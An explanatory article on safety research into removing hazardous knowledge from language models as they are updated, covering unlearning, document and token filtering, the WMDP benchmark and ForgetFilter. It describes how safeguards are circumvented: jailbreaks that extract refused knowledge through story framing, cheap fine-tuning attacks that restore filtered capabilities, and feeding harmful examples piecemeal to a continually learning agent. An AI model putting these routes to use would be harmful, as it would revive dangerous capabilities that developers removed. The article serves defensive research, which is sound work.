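# Removing hazardous knowledge from language models as they are updated: unlearning filters and how they fail

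## What removing knowledge from a changing model means

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer shows some chosen piece of knowledge. The idea grew out of privacy law. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) recount in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that, from about 2016, technical experts and policymakers saw it as a way to honour the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people demand that a company delete their personal data. Although a company can easily delete a row from a database, it is hard to remove that row's influence from a model that has already trained on it.

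More recently, researchers have tried unlearning on hazardous knowledge, meaning information that could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly through biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pick up some of this knowledge from the text they train on. Their training continues after release, as developers revise them, customers adapt them to their own work, and at least one company retrains a model on its users' reactions several times a day. Any such update can teach a model something dangerous or restore knowledge that a developer had removed.

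### Weights, loss and gradient

A language model consists of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, simple units loosely inspired by neurons pass signals through layers, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between units.

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong these predictions are. For a single token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the harbour clock in the invented town of Velm runs eleven minutes fast. After the words "the harbour clock in Velm runs", a model that has not been trained on text about Velm might give "eleven" a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9.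 After training on enough pages about Velm, it might give 0.95, for a loss of 0.05.

The gradient is the direction, across all the weights at once, in which a small change increases the loss on an example fastest. Each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction, so that the model fits the example better, and training repeats this an enormous number of times. These steps all change the same weights, so the weights that come to encode Velm's clock are also used for clocks, harbours and numbers in general. As Bogen and colleagues stress, nobody can later find the fact in the model and remove it cleanly.

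### Who changes the weights, and when

Pretraining comes first and takes the most computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the model trains on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples or with rewards for good answers, then turns the raw text predictor into an assistant or adapts it to a field such as radiology.

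After release, developers keep fine-tuning a model to keep it current without repeating the pretraining. They have mostly released these periodic updates as separate versions. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy, with the weights staying fixed while people use the model.

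Customers can change a model's weights too. OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which the customer supplies a program that scores answers, and OpenAI's algorithm shifts the weights towards answers that score well. OpenAI is closing that service and no longer accepts new users. Existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Amazon's cloud division, however, extended its own service to twelve more open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in March 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). One of the twelve is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

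In continual learning, a model keeps updating on new data, possibly while in use, with no pause between versions. According to the Oxford post, this had not yet arrived at scale for the most advanced models as of January 2026, but the coding company Cursor has come fairly close. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions with its Composer model, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the result, all in about five hours. Each release is still a frozen snapshot, and rewards for code edits probably teach habits more than facts, so Composer is unlikely to be learning virology from its users. But updates can now be hours apart, and test results for the old weights do not automatically hold for the new ones.

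Control over the training data also changes from stage to stage. The developer chooses the data for pretraining and periodic updates, a customer chooses the fine-tuning data, and users unintentionally supply much of the data for continual learning.

A chatbot can appear to have learned something when its weights haven't changed. When it recalls someone's name from last week or answers from an uploaded report, it is usually because text from a memory file or the report has been added to its input. If a stored document contains something dangerous, the operator can delete it. It is easier to miss that information removed from the weights can survive elsewhere. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists document stores, search indexes, long-term memories and caches as places where this can happen. For example, a model whose weights no longer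 hold the fact about the Velm clock will still answer correctly if the town guide is in its input.

### Forget sets and retain sets

Removing knowledge requires specifying it, usually with examples. The forget set is a collection of texts or questions that represents the knowledge to remove, and the retain set represents the knowledge to keep. Many methods train on both sets at once to degrade the model's performance on the forget set while keeping its behaviour on the retain set steady.

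In privacy work, the two sets divide the original training data into one person's records and everything else. Hazardous knowledge is seldom labelled so clearly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that researchers here assemble both sets as samples to represent an ability, and neither set need match any part of the training data. The samples can therefore have gaps. For example, a forget set for Velm might include the town guide but miss a ferry timetable that prints harbour time beside true time.

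### Suppressing, erasing, or matching a retrained model

Removing the fact about the clock could mean three different things, and much of the confusion in this field comes from mixing them up.

Suppression means that the fact stops appearing in outputs. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model until it gives "eleven" a probability of 0.001 when asked how many minutes fast the harbour clock in Velm runs, the same as before it was trained on any text about the town. The removal looks perfect on that question. But when asked what the clock shows as the noon ferry leaves on time, the model answers 12:11, because the fact is still in the weights. Even if the developer suppressed that answer too, a few training examples about Velm might restore "eleven", whereas a model never trained on text about the town would need hundreds.

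This model does not achieve erasure. Knowledge is erased when it is no longer in the weights, so that recovering it takes as much training as learning it afresh. The comparison with fresh learning is essential because any capable model can learn the clock's error with training. The suppressed model needs very little, which shows that the knowledge is still in its weights.

The third goal is to match a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. In the survey *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) express this as minimising the distance *D*(*p*, *p*\*), where *p* and *p*\* are the probabilities that the edited and retrained models give to possible answers. Xu and colleagues give a stricter version, which they call exact unlearning. Training involves chance, so retraining could produce a range of weights. Exact unlearning requires the edited weights to follow the same distribution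 as the retrained ones, so agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough.

The gap between those two versions is large. Lee and colleagues trained a small model (100 million weights) on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a twin on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the twin's outputs on both languages until their outputs nearly matched. By the output standard, this is ideal unlearning of Korean. Yet when they trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned the language far faster than the twin. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs, was about as slow as the twin. All three behaved alike before the Korean training, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from its old weights. Removing a whole language from a tiny model is very different from removing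 a few dangerous protocols from a large one, but the team saw the same pattern in arithmetic, where they tried to remove multiplication and division.

Retraining also has the opposite weakness as a standard, because a model can match it exactly and still produce the answer. If the retraining data leaves out the Velm town guide but keeps the ferry timetable, the new model can work out the eleven minutes by subtraction. Bogen and colleagues make the same point with a deleted phone number, which a model may still generate from what it has learned about other numbers. The worry is more serious for weapons-related knowledge. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model may rebuild a removed capability by combining harmless facts it has kept. They consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because it deals with specific, identifiable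 records instead of broad abilities.

Ren and colleagues suggest that suppressing harmful knowledge in a model's outputs may be enough, whereas data protection law may demand real removal. Suppression is a reasonable goal if the model's weights never change and never leave the developer's servers, since outsiders then see only its outputs. It is much harder to defend for a model that will be trained again, because further training can bring suppressed knowledge back.

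### Refusal training

Refusal training, the most common safeguard in chatbots, has an even more limited goal. Developers fine-tune the model on dangerous requests paired with polite refusals, or reward it for declining. This teaches the model when not to answer but leaves the knowledge in place, and people regularly extract it with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to avoid triggering a refusal. A refusal-trained model might decline to discuss public clocks in Velm and then reveal the eleven minutes in a short story about a man who misses his ferry. The refusals are also stored in the same weights as everything else, so an update can weaken them.

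*The WMDP Benchmark*, an announcement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, says that existing safeguards teach a model to suppress knowledge or refuse requests, while unlearning removes the knowledge "altogether". This is a fair statement of the aim, but it was optimistic about the results. Lee and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods also suppress capabilities instead of removing them. Ren and colleagues even count training a model to say "I don't know" about the forget set as a form of unlearning, though this seems to differ from refusal training only in the wording of the reply.

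### WMDP, the usual yardstick

To compare methods, most researchers measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. An earlier version had 4,157, and both figures still circulate. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from scenarios of how an attacker might use a model, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

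A public list of questions about how to make a weapon would itself help people make weapons, so Li and colleagues wrote proxy questions, which ask about a precursor to the dangerous knowledge, a neighbouring topic, or a single component. They assumed that a model that does badly on these questions will also do badly on the dangerous knowledge itself. To check this, they used 122 biology questions that reviewers had withheld during the writing as too sensitive to publish. They tested two models on these private questions before and after unlearning, and both scored about the same as on the public ones. This is encouraging for biology, but the check did not cover chemistry or cyberattacks.

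Each question has four options, so blind guessing gets 25% right on average. The scorer takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, so even a model that produces only gibberish scores near 25%. Over the full set, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is about 0.7 percentage points. Before any unlearning, Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 65.5% on the biology questions and 42.9% on the cybersecurity questions in the earlier version of the test. A method succeeds by this measure if it lowers such scores towards 25% without reducing general knowledge, which researchers usually check with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects.

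A score near chance on a multiple-choice test shows that the model no longer reliably picks the right answer, but its weights may still hold that answer. High scores also need careful interpretation because, as Li and colleagues note, a model may know the facts but lack the reasoning to combine them into a weapon.

WMDP also comes with forget sets, made up of research papers for biology and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. Li and colleagues did no unlearning for chemistry because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability. They used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set after finding that their method worked better when the forget and retain sets had little in common. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses WMDP's documents as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain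 set, and one of its two test models is Zephyr-7B.

### Four places to put a filter

A developer who wants to keep the Velm clock out of an updated model can step in at four points.

The earliest place to intervene is the training data. A data filter removes the town guide, or just the sentence about the clock, before the model trains on it. The model then has nothing to unlearn, but only if the filter catches every source, including the timetable. The filter also can't control what a customer adds later.

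During training, the developer can modify the gradients. The town guide stays in the data and the model still processes it, but the training procedure shrinks, blocks or redirects the change that the page would have made to the weights.

Unlearning in the narrow sense means editing a model's weights after an update is finished. Its appeal is largely that it requires less labelling than filtering. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, standard unlearning methods needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering would have required labelling all of it. The drawback is that the model has already learned the hazardous knowledge, and the edit may only suppress it.

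The last point at which a filter can act is the prompt. An input filter checks the user's prompt and blocks questions about Velm before they reach the model. Many systems add an output filter that checks the reply. Both filters are quick to install and correct because they leave the weights unchanged. For the same reason, neither affects a copy of the weights running on someone else's computer.

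## Filtering documents and tokens before an update

Most of the evidence on data filters comes from pretraining, where researchers can compare a model trained on all the data with an otherwise identical model trained on filtered data. A developer can run the same kind of filter on the data for any later update, but it only stops the model from learning new hazardous knowledge and does not remove what the model has already learned.

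### From keyword screen to training run

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter with all the usual steps, intended to keep weapons-related biology out of language models with 6.9 billion weights. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

Their filter starts with a keyword screen. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extracted key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, and a program then searched every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them went straight into the training set. This search cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents with very little computation.

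Keywords are a crude guide because a news report about a hospital outbreak can contain several of them. A model called a classifier therefore reads each document the keyword screen flags and estimates the probability that it is hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a small text model, ModernBERT-Large, for this task on 198,184 labelled examples. Experts had labelled the weapons-related and general biology documents, and a language model had labelled the rest. Because the classifier read only flagged documents, it needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the language model on the filtered data.

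Running the keyword screen before the classifier saves money. The classifier can clear harmless documents that the screen flagged, but hazardous documents that avoided the keywords, perhaps because they were in another language, never reach it. If the screen flags 98% of hazardous documents and the classifier recognises 97% of those, the pipeline catches about 95%.

The developer also has to choose a threshold, the probability above which the filter discards a document. A low threshold catches more hazardous documents but also discards more harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the keyword screen flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Their weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier during annealing, a shorter final stage on selected, higher-quality text. In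 that stage it removed 4.96% of the documents, compared with 9.36% for the strong filter.

The documents that replace the removed ones can affect what else the model learns. If a developer replaces thousands of biology papers with random web pages, the model will learn less biology in general. For the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues instead used replacement documents that the keyword screen had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

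### What a 99% accurate filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer collects a million documents for an update, and 1,000 of them are hazardous. The filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly removes 1% of the rest. Fifty hazardous documents remain, and the developer loses 9,990 harmless ones. The filter classifies 99% of the documents correctly, yet more than nine in ten of those it discards are harmless, because harmless documents are far more common.

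A different threshold would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. The rates in this table are invented, and the middle row shows the filter just described.

| Threshold | Hazardous documents caught | Harmless documents wrongly removed | Hazardous documents left | Harmless documents lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 |
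| Low | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 |

A filter makes most of its mistakes on text that resembles its target, so losing 1% of the harmless documents overall can mean losing a much larger share of those on related subjects. If all 9,990 documents came from a set of 50,000 general biology papers, the model would lose a fifth of those papers and almost nothing else.

The effect of the 50 remaining documents depends on how often each fact is repeated. A fact that appears in one document has a 5% chance of getting through the filter. If it appears in 20 documents, and the filter's mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that at least one copy gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A single copy may be too little for a model to learn from, but this becomes less likely as models need fewer examples to learn.

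Published classifier scores are also hard to interpret because hazardous documents are rare. Researchers usually report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are hazardous) with recall (the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags). The filter in the middle row would have an F1 of 0.97 on a test set in which half of the documents are hazardous, but only 0.16 on the developer's million documents.

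### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A hazardous passage may take up two lines of a long and otherwise useful document, and models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which learned some basic French from occasional French phrases quoted on English web pages. To prevent this, a document filter would have to discard all of those pages.

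Rathi and Radford instead flag individual tokens, and they tried two ways of dealing with them. In loss masking, the model reads the whole text but the training procedure ignores its predictions of the flagged tokens. The loss for a document becomes

−Σ *m*ₜ ln *p*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is the probability that the model gave to the token at position *t*, and *m*ₜ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. Take a travel article that mentions the harbour clock in Velm. If the filter flags "eleven minutes fast", no training step pushes the model to predict those words, but it still learns from the rest of the article. The flagged words stay visible as context, however. If the next sentence advises visitors to subtract eleven from whatever the clock shows, and the filter misses it, the model learns the fact anyway.

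The other version, removal, also replaces each flagged token with a blank placeholder. This keeps the flagged words out of the model's input but leaves gaps in the text.

Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or computer security depending on the context. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They selected about 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They extended each label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". This process is too slow for a full training set, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier, whose labels differed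 from the originals on about 11% of tokens.

The experiments used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and biology for the adjacent knowledge that a developer would want to keep, because the models were too small to show any dangerous abilities. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and were trained on educational web pages. In one set of runs, the share of tokens discarded ranged from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering damaged biology knowledge less than document filtering did.

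After token removal, the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. These factors exaggerate the practical difference, because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate gap in loss corresponds to a very large gap in compute. The figure of 7,000 also probably relies on extending the curve for unfiltered models below the smallest one, since the models in the study span less than a factor of 1,000 in compute if compute grows with the square of model size, as is usual in such experiments. Both kinds of filtering brought the models close to chance on two medical exams. The two methods differed more clearly when the models had to write answers to common health questions. Token filtering cut the correctness of the answers by a factor of ten or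 more, and document filtering had a milder effect.

A model can learn to refuse questions on a topic even after that topic has been filtered from its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The token-removal model declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without declining noticeably more of the others. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that the task is easy for the token-removal model because it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That distinction would not help a developer who wanted the model to refuse questions on one filtered topic and answer them on another.

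Token filtering seems well suited to updates, because the developer may have too little new text to throw away whole papers. But it depends heavily on good labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A lower threshold made up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, though the model also lost some general ability. They also warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get past the filter. Methods that act during training, such as DETER and selective gradient masking, give the developer another chance to catch what a data filter misses.

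### How much the models fail to learn

The best evidence on hazardous biology itself comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained three models from scratch on unfiltered, weakly filtered and strongly filtered data. They stopped at 550 billion tokens per model because the unfiltered model had reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions, which was high enough to show an effect of filtering.

They also found that always choosing the longest answer to those questions gives a score of 46%, so a model can look knowledgeable without knowing any biology. They made two stricter tests. One drops the questions that three other models all guessed correctly from the answer options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and hides the alternatives, so the model has to judge each possible answer separately. On the second test, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. On the multiple-choice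 test, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but kept more of the knowledge than models treated with circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity. The filtered models showed no clear loss of general knowledge or common sense.

Anthropic's experiment had a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents. At the threshold they chose, filtering reduced the score on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a 33% reduction because they measure from the 25% expected from guessing, and the score fell from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points above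 that level. Scores for general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly.

It is unclear why the effect was so much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*. The unfiltered model already knew little of the material, and the filter covered several fields instead of one. Anthropic's team also chose a threshold that spared useful knowledge, while O'Brien and colleagues deliberately discarded too much. The two experiments may simply have made different trade-offs between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping useful knowledge.

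Chen and colleagues built six kinds of classifier, from a simple list of names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. Claude did best in testing, with an F1 of 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that reached 0.94. They then tried a two-step filter that combined the small model with Claude, which should have been more accurate. But a language model trained on the data it filtered scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that the filter failed because real training documents differ too much from their test documents, which Claude had written. A developer who picks a filter by its test score could therefore pick a useless one, and would only find out after training a model on the filtered data.

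### Whether fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

Fine-tuning should take longer to teach a filtered model the missing knowledge than to revive knowledge that a model merely suppresses. Chen and colleagues left testing this prediction to future work, but three other teams have tested it.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the documents in WMDP's biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models regained some knowledge but remained well below the unfiltered model. Dozens or hundreds of steps usually undo other safeguards, and the filtered models resisted the fine-tuning more than ten times as long as those with circuit breaking.

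The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, which is closer to an ordinary update. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though the articles had nothing to do with weapons. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. This may be the study's most useful result for a developer who plans to keep updating a model, because it suggests that filtering keeps working after training on unrelated data.

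Filtering is much less effective when the hazardous information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in front of each question. Both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still read and reason about biology, so a search tool would give them much of the information the filter had removed. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with an abstract in the prompt.

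Rathi and Radford used a slightly different measure, the number of tokens of medical text a filtered model must be trained on before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered one. They compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. Among models with 1.8 billion weights, those trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as those treated with RMU, while loss masking raised the number threefold and document filtering only 1.5-fold. O'Brien and colleagues had found a far bigger advantage for document filtering, but they compared it with a different method and used a filter designed to remove more than necessary.

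The most pessimistic results come from biology models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters. Such models help to design medicines, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

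The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. Their broadest filter removed about 5% of the sequences, including non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Predictions for other proteins barely changed. In one of the largest filtered models, a single family of viruses, the retroviruses, accounted for roughly three quarters of the loss in sequence prediction.

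Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kinds of sequence they had removed. On average, this restored performance to the level of the unfiltered models, both in predicting sequences and the effects of mutations. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took between 12 and 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost 47 to 79 US dollars. The fine-tuning slightly worsened predictions for non-viral proteins.

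O'Brien and colleagues call filtering tamper-resistant, while Maiwald and colleagues say it is not durable. The two results are close in dollar terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 50 dollars in rented computing power. They say 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance, although O'Brien and colleagues report that a gap remained. Much of the disagreement is about the standard of comparison. Filtering is very durable compared with circuit breaking, but O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps are not many in absolute terms.

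They argue that data, rather than computing power, will be the attacker's main obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. The difficulty of getting data is central for language models, but it offers little protection for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are already in public databases.

The attack data also differed in how much of the removed material they restored. The protein models trained on sequences from the families that the filter had removed. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded 8.42% of the documents in a set of 500 billion tokens. If those documents were of average length, the filter removed about 42 billion tokens, and the attack used less than 1% as many. An attacker with more data might have closed the gap. But much of what the filter discarded was probably harmless, so the attack documents may have contained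 a good share of the hazardous material.

The measures also differ. The protein models had to predict viral sequences, which is what the fine-tuning trained them to do. The language models had to answer questions about particular facts, some of which may not have appeared in the attack documents.

The domain probably matters too, because viral proteins have a lot in common with other proteins. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, its predictions about viral mutations improved enough to close 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead. An update full of ordinary virology papers might restore more than the Wikipedia result in *Deep Ignorance* suggests, because articles on general subjects have little to do with weapons biology.

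It is also unclear what happens in much larger models. The cost of recovery in the protein models rose with size, from about $15 at 650 million weights to as much as $79 at 3 billion. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training. Both trends were measured in models far smaller than today's leading ones.

### When the updates keep coming

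A filter removes hazardous material only from the data it screens. A developer who filtered the pretraining data and then trained on unfiltered news, code or customer documents could accidentally teach the model everything the filter had kept out. Rathi and Radford see an advantage in being able to teach a filtered model this material later, since a developer could release the filtered model to the public and train the missing material into a version for vetted users without starting again.

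So the filter has to run at every update, and its misses add up. If each monthly update contains a million documents like those in the earlier example, 600 hazardous documents will get through in a year. Cursor's Composer gets a new version about every five hours. At that pace, the filter would have to run several times a day, and people would have little time to check its decisions. Keyword lists also go out of date as new techniques get new names. ForgetFilter instead screens update data by how fast a model forgets it.

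Continual learning also makes filtering harder because the filter may never see all the harmful material at once. A provider can examine a customer's whole fine-tuning dataset before training begins. But according to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on AI agents that learn while in use, a malicious user could feed such an agent harmful examples one by one, which would be much harder to detect. Suppose a user mentions in one conversation that the noon ferry from Velm always leaves on time. Weeks later, they mention that the harbour clock showed 12:11 as the noon ferry left. Neither remark alone reveals that the clock is fast, but a model that learns from both can work it out. A filter that scored each conversation separately would pass both.

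The developer could run the filter on a user's whole history, but that takes more computing power and would still miss pieces that came from several people. The post compares the situation to open-weight models, which anyone can already fine-tune on any data. Filtering the pretraining data would still slow an attacker down, but it would lose much of its protective value.

This argument is strongest for agents that store what they learn in their weights. If an agent keeps its lessons as written notes instead, a filter can check what it retained as well as what it was shown. The developer could read the two remarks about Velm side by side, notice what they imply together and delete them, which nobody can do with a change spread across billions of weights. The post also suggests switching off learning for certain exchanges, which would work for either kind of agent if something recognises those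 exchanges in time.

An agent reads its written notes as part of its input, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered hazardous questions well when the information was in their input. If a dangerous passage gets into the notes, filtering the pretraining data will therefore do little to stop the agent from using it. The developer then has to rely mostly on the filter applied to the notes, but can at least inspect that filter, correct it and run it again on everything stored so far.

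### What developers filter today

Some developers of biology models disclose what they filter out. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, an open-weight model of genomes, exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The protein model ESM3-open leaves out a large set of viral proteins. But researchers from Scale AI, Princeton and several other organisations tested filtered models like these and found that harmful knowledge may remain in them and that common techniques can recover it. Another team improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing viruses, though Maiwald and colleagues note that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed.

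Developers of general-purpose chatbots disclose less. Rathi and Radford write that most leading companies use basic data filtering as part of their safety measures, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements in 2025 and found none that explained precisely what the company had filtered, how much it had removed or how it had checked the result.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, is similarly brief. Its account of the training data mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Classification could mean a filter for weapons-related text, or only one for spam and low-quality pages. An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse has said publicly that the company did not rely on filtering to guard against chemical and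 biological weapons because removing only the most specific information made little difference, and removing enough to matter would probably have made the models much less useful for science.

Mythos 5.1 still has a good deal of dangerous ability, whatever Anthropic removed. The company judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable 5.1, the version for the general public, has the same weights. The two differ in the safeguards around the model, which block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity for the public and are looser for vetted users.

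## Filtering update data by how fast the model forgets it

Unlike keyword screens and classifiers, which assess a document's content, ForgetFilter filters documents by how quickly a model forgets them. Zhao, Deng and colleagues introduced the method in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (2023). They were the first to screen a language model's fine-tuning data this way, though they acknowledge that researchers had already used forgetting to find mislabelled images.

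Zhao and colleagues considered a business that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own customer-service logs, some of which contain abuse. They found that safety fine-tuning, a further round of training on examples of good behaviour, quickly corrects the chatbot's behaviour but also makes it forget some of what the business wanted it to learn. It forgets the unsafe examples much faster than the useful ones, though, and they based their filter on that difference.

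### How ForgetFilter works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Save a copy of the model.
2. Train the model on all the new data, good and bad.
3. Train it further on safe examples only.
4. Measure how much of each new example the model has forgotten, and discard every example whose forgetting rate is above a threshold.
5. Go back to the saved copy and train it on the examples that remain.

The developer uses the model from steps 2 and 3 only for measurement and can then throw it away. The final model never trains on anything the filter caught.

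The forgetting rate of an example is

*r* = *s*(*f*(*x*, *θ*₀), *y*) − *s*(*f*(*x*, *θ*ₜ), *y*)

Here *x* is the beginning of the example and *y* is the rest. The continuation of *x* by a model with weights *θ* is *f*(*x*, *θ*). The weights are *θ*₀ at the end of step 2 and *θ*ₜ after *t* steps of safe training. The function *s* is ROUGE-1, which scores the word overlap between two texts from 0 to 1.

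Suppose the logs contain an insulting reply to a customer. After step 2, the model reproduces it with an overlap of 0.90. After the safe training, the overlap falls to 0.30, so the forgetting rate is 0.60. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1, so the filter removes the insult. A reply about refunds whose overlap falls only from 0.90 to 0.85 has a rate of 0.05, so the filter keeps it.

### Results on bias, toxicity and harmful advice

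Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on three kinds of unsafe content. For bias, they used questions that don't contain enough information to answer, such as which of two students who left university wanted to start a family. The safe answer is "unknown", and the unsafe one is the stereotype. The toxic examples came from a large collection of text that an automatic classifier had scored, and the harmful advice came from chatbot conversations. They mixed the unsafe examples with safe ones and with ordinary questions and instructions, for a total of 5,000 examples. They ran the filter with LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023.

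The table gives the filter's F1 score for different shares of unsafe examples in the data.

| Type of content | 25% unsafe | 50% unsafe | 75% unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | 82.3% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| Toxicity | 81.2% | 84.7% | 86.3% |
| Harmful advice | 68.7% | 72.2% | 73.4% |

If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 72.2% means the filter misses 27.8% of the 2,500 harmful examples, or about 695, and discards the same number of harmless ones. The number missed is probably higher, because all three scores for harmful advice are consistent with a filter that catches about 59% of the harmful examples and wrongly removes about 4% of the others. That filter would miss more than 1,000 harmful examples.

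F1 depends on how common the unsafe examples are, so a filter with those fixed error rates would produce the same rise in scores. Zhao and colleagues instead take the rise as evidence that the filter becomes more accurate when the data contain more unsafe material. If only 50 of the 5,000 examples were unsafe, which is closer to an ordinary update, a filter with the same error rates would have an F1 of about 20%.

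The filter looks better when judged by the model trained on the filtered data. In the next table, the bias score is (1 − *a*)(2*q* − 1), where *a* is the share of questions that the model correctly answers with "unknown" and *q* is the share of stereotyped answers among its other answers. A model that never answered "unknown" and chose the stereotype 78.5% of the time would score 0.57. The toxicity score comes from an automatic classifier, and the task score measures reading comprehension.

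| Training | Bias | Task score | Toxicity | Task score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the mixed data | 0.00 | 45.7 | 0.03 | 45.7 |
| Mixed data, no protection | 0.57 | 82.4 | 0.45 | 76.6 |
| Mixed data, then safety fine-tuning | 0.01 | 75.7 | 0.05 | 68.1 |
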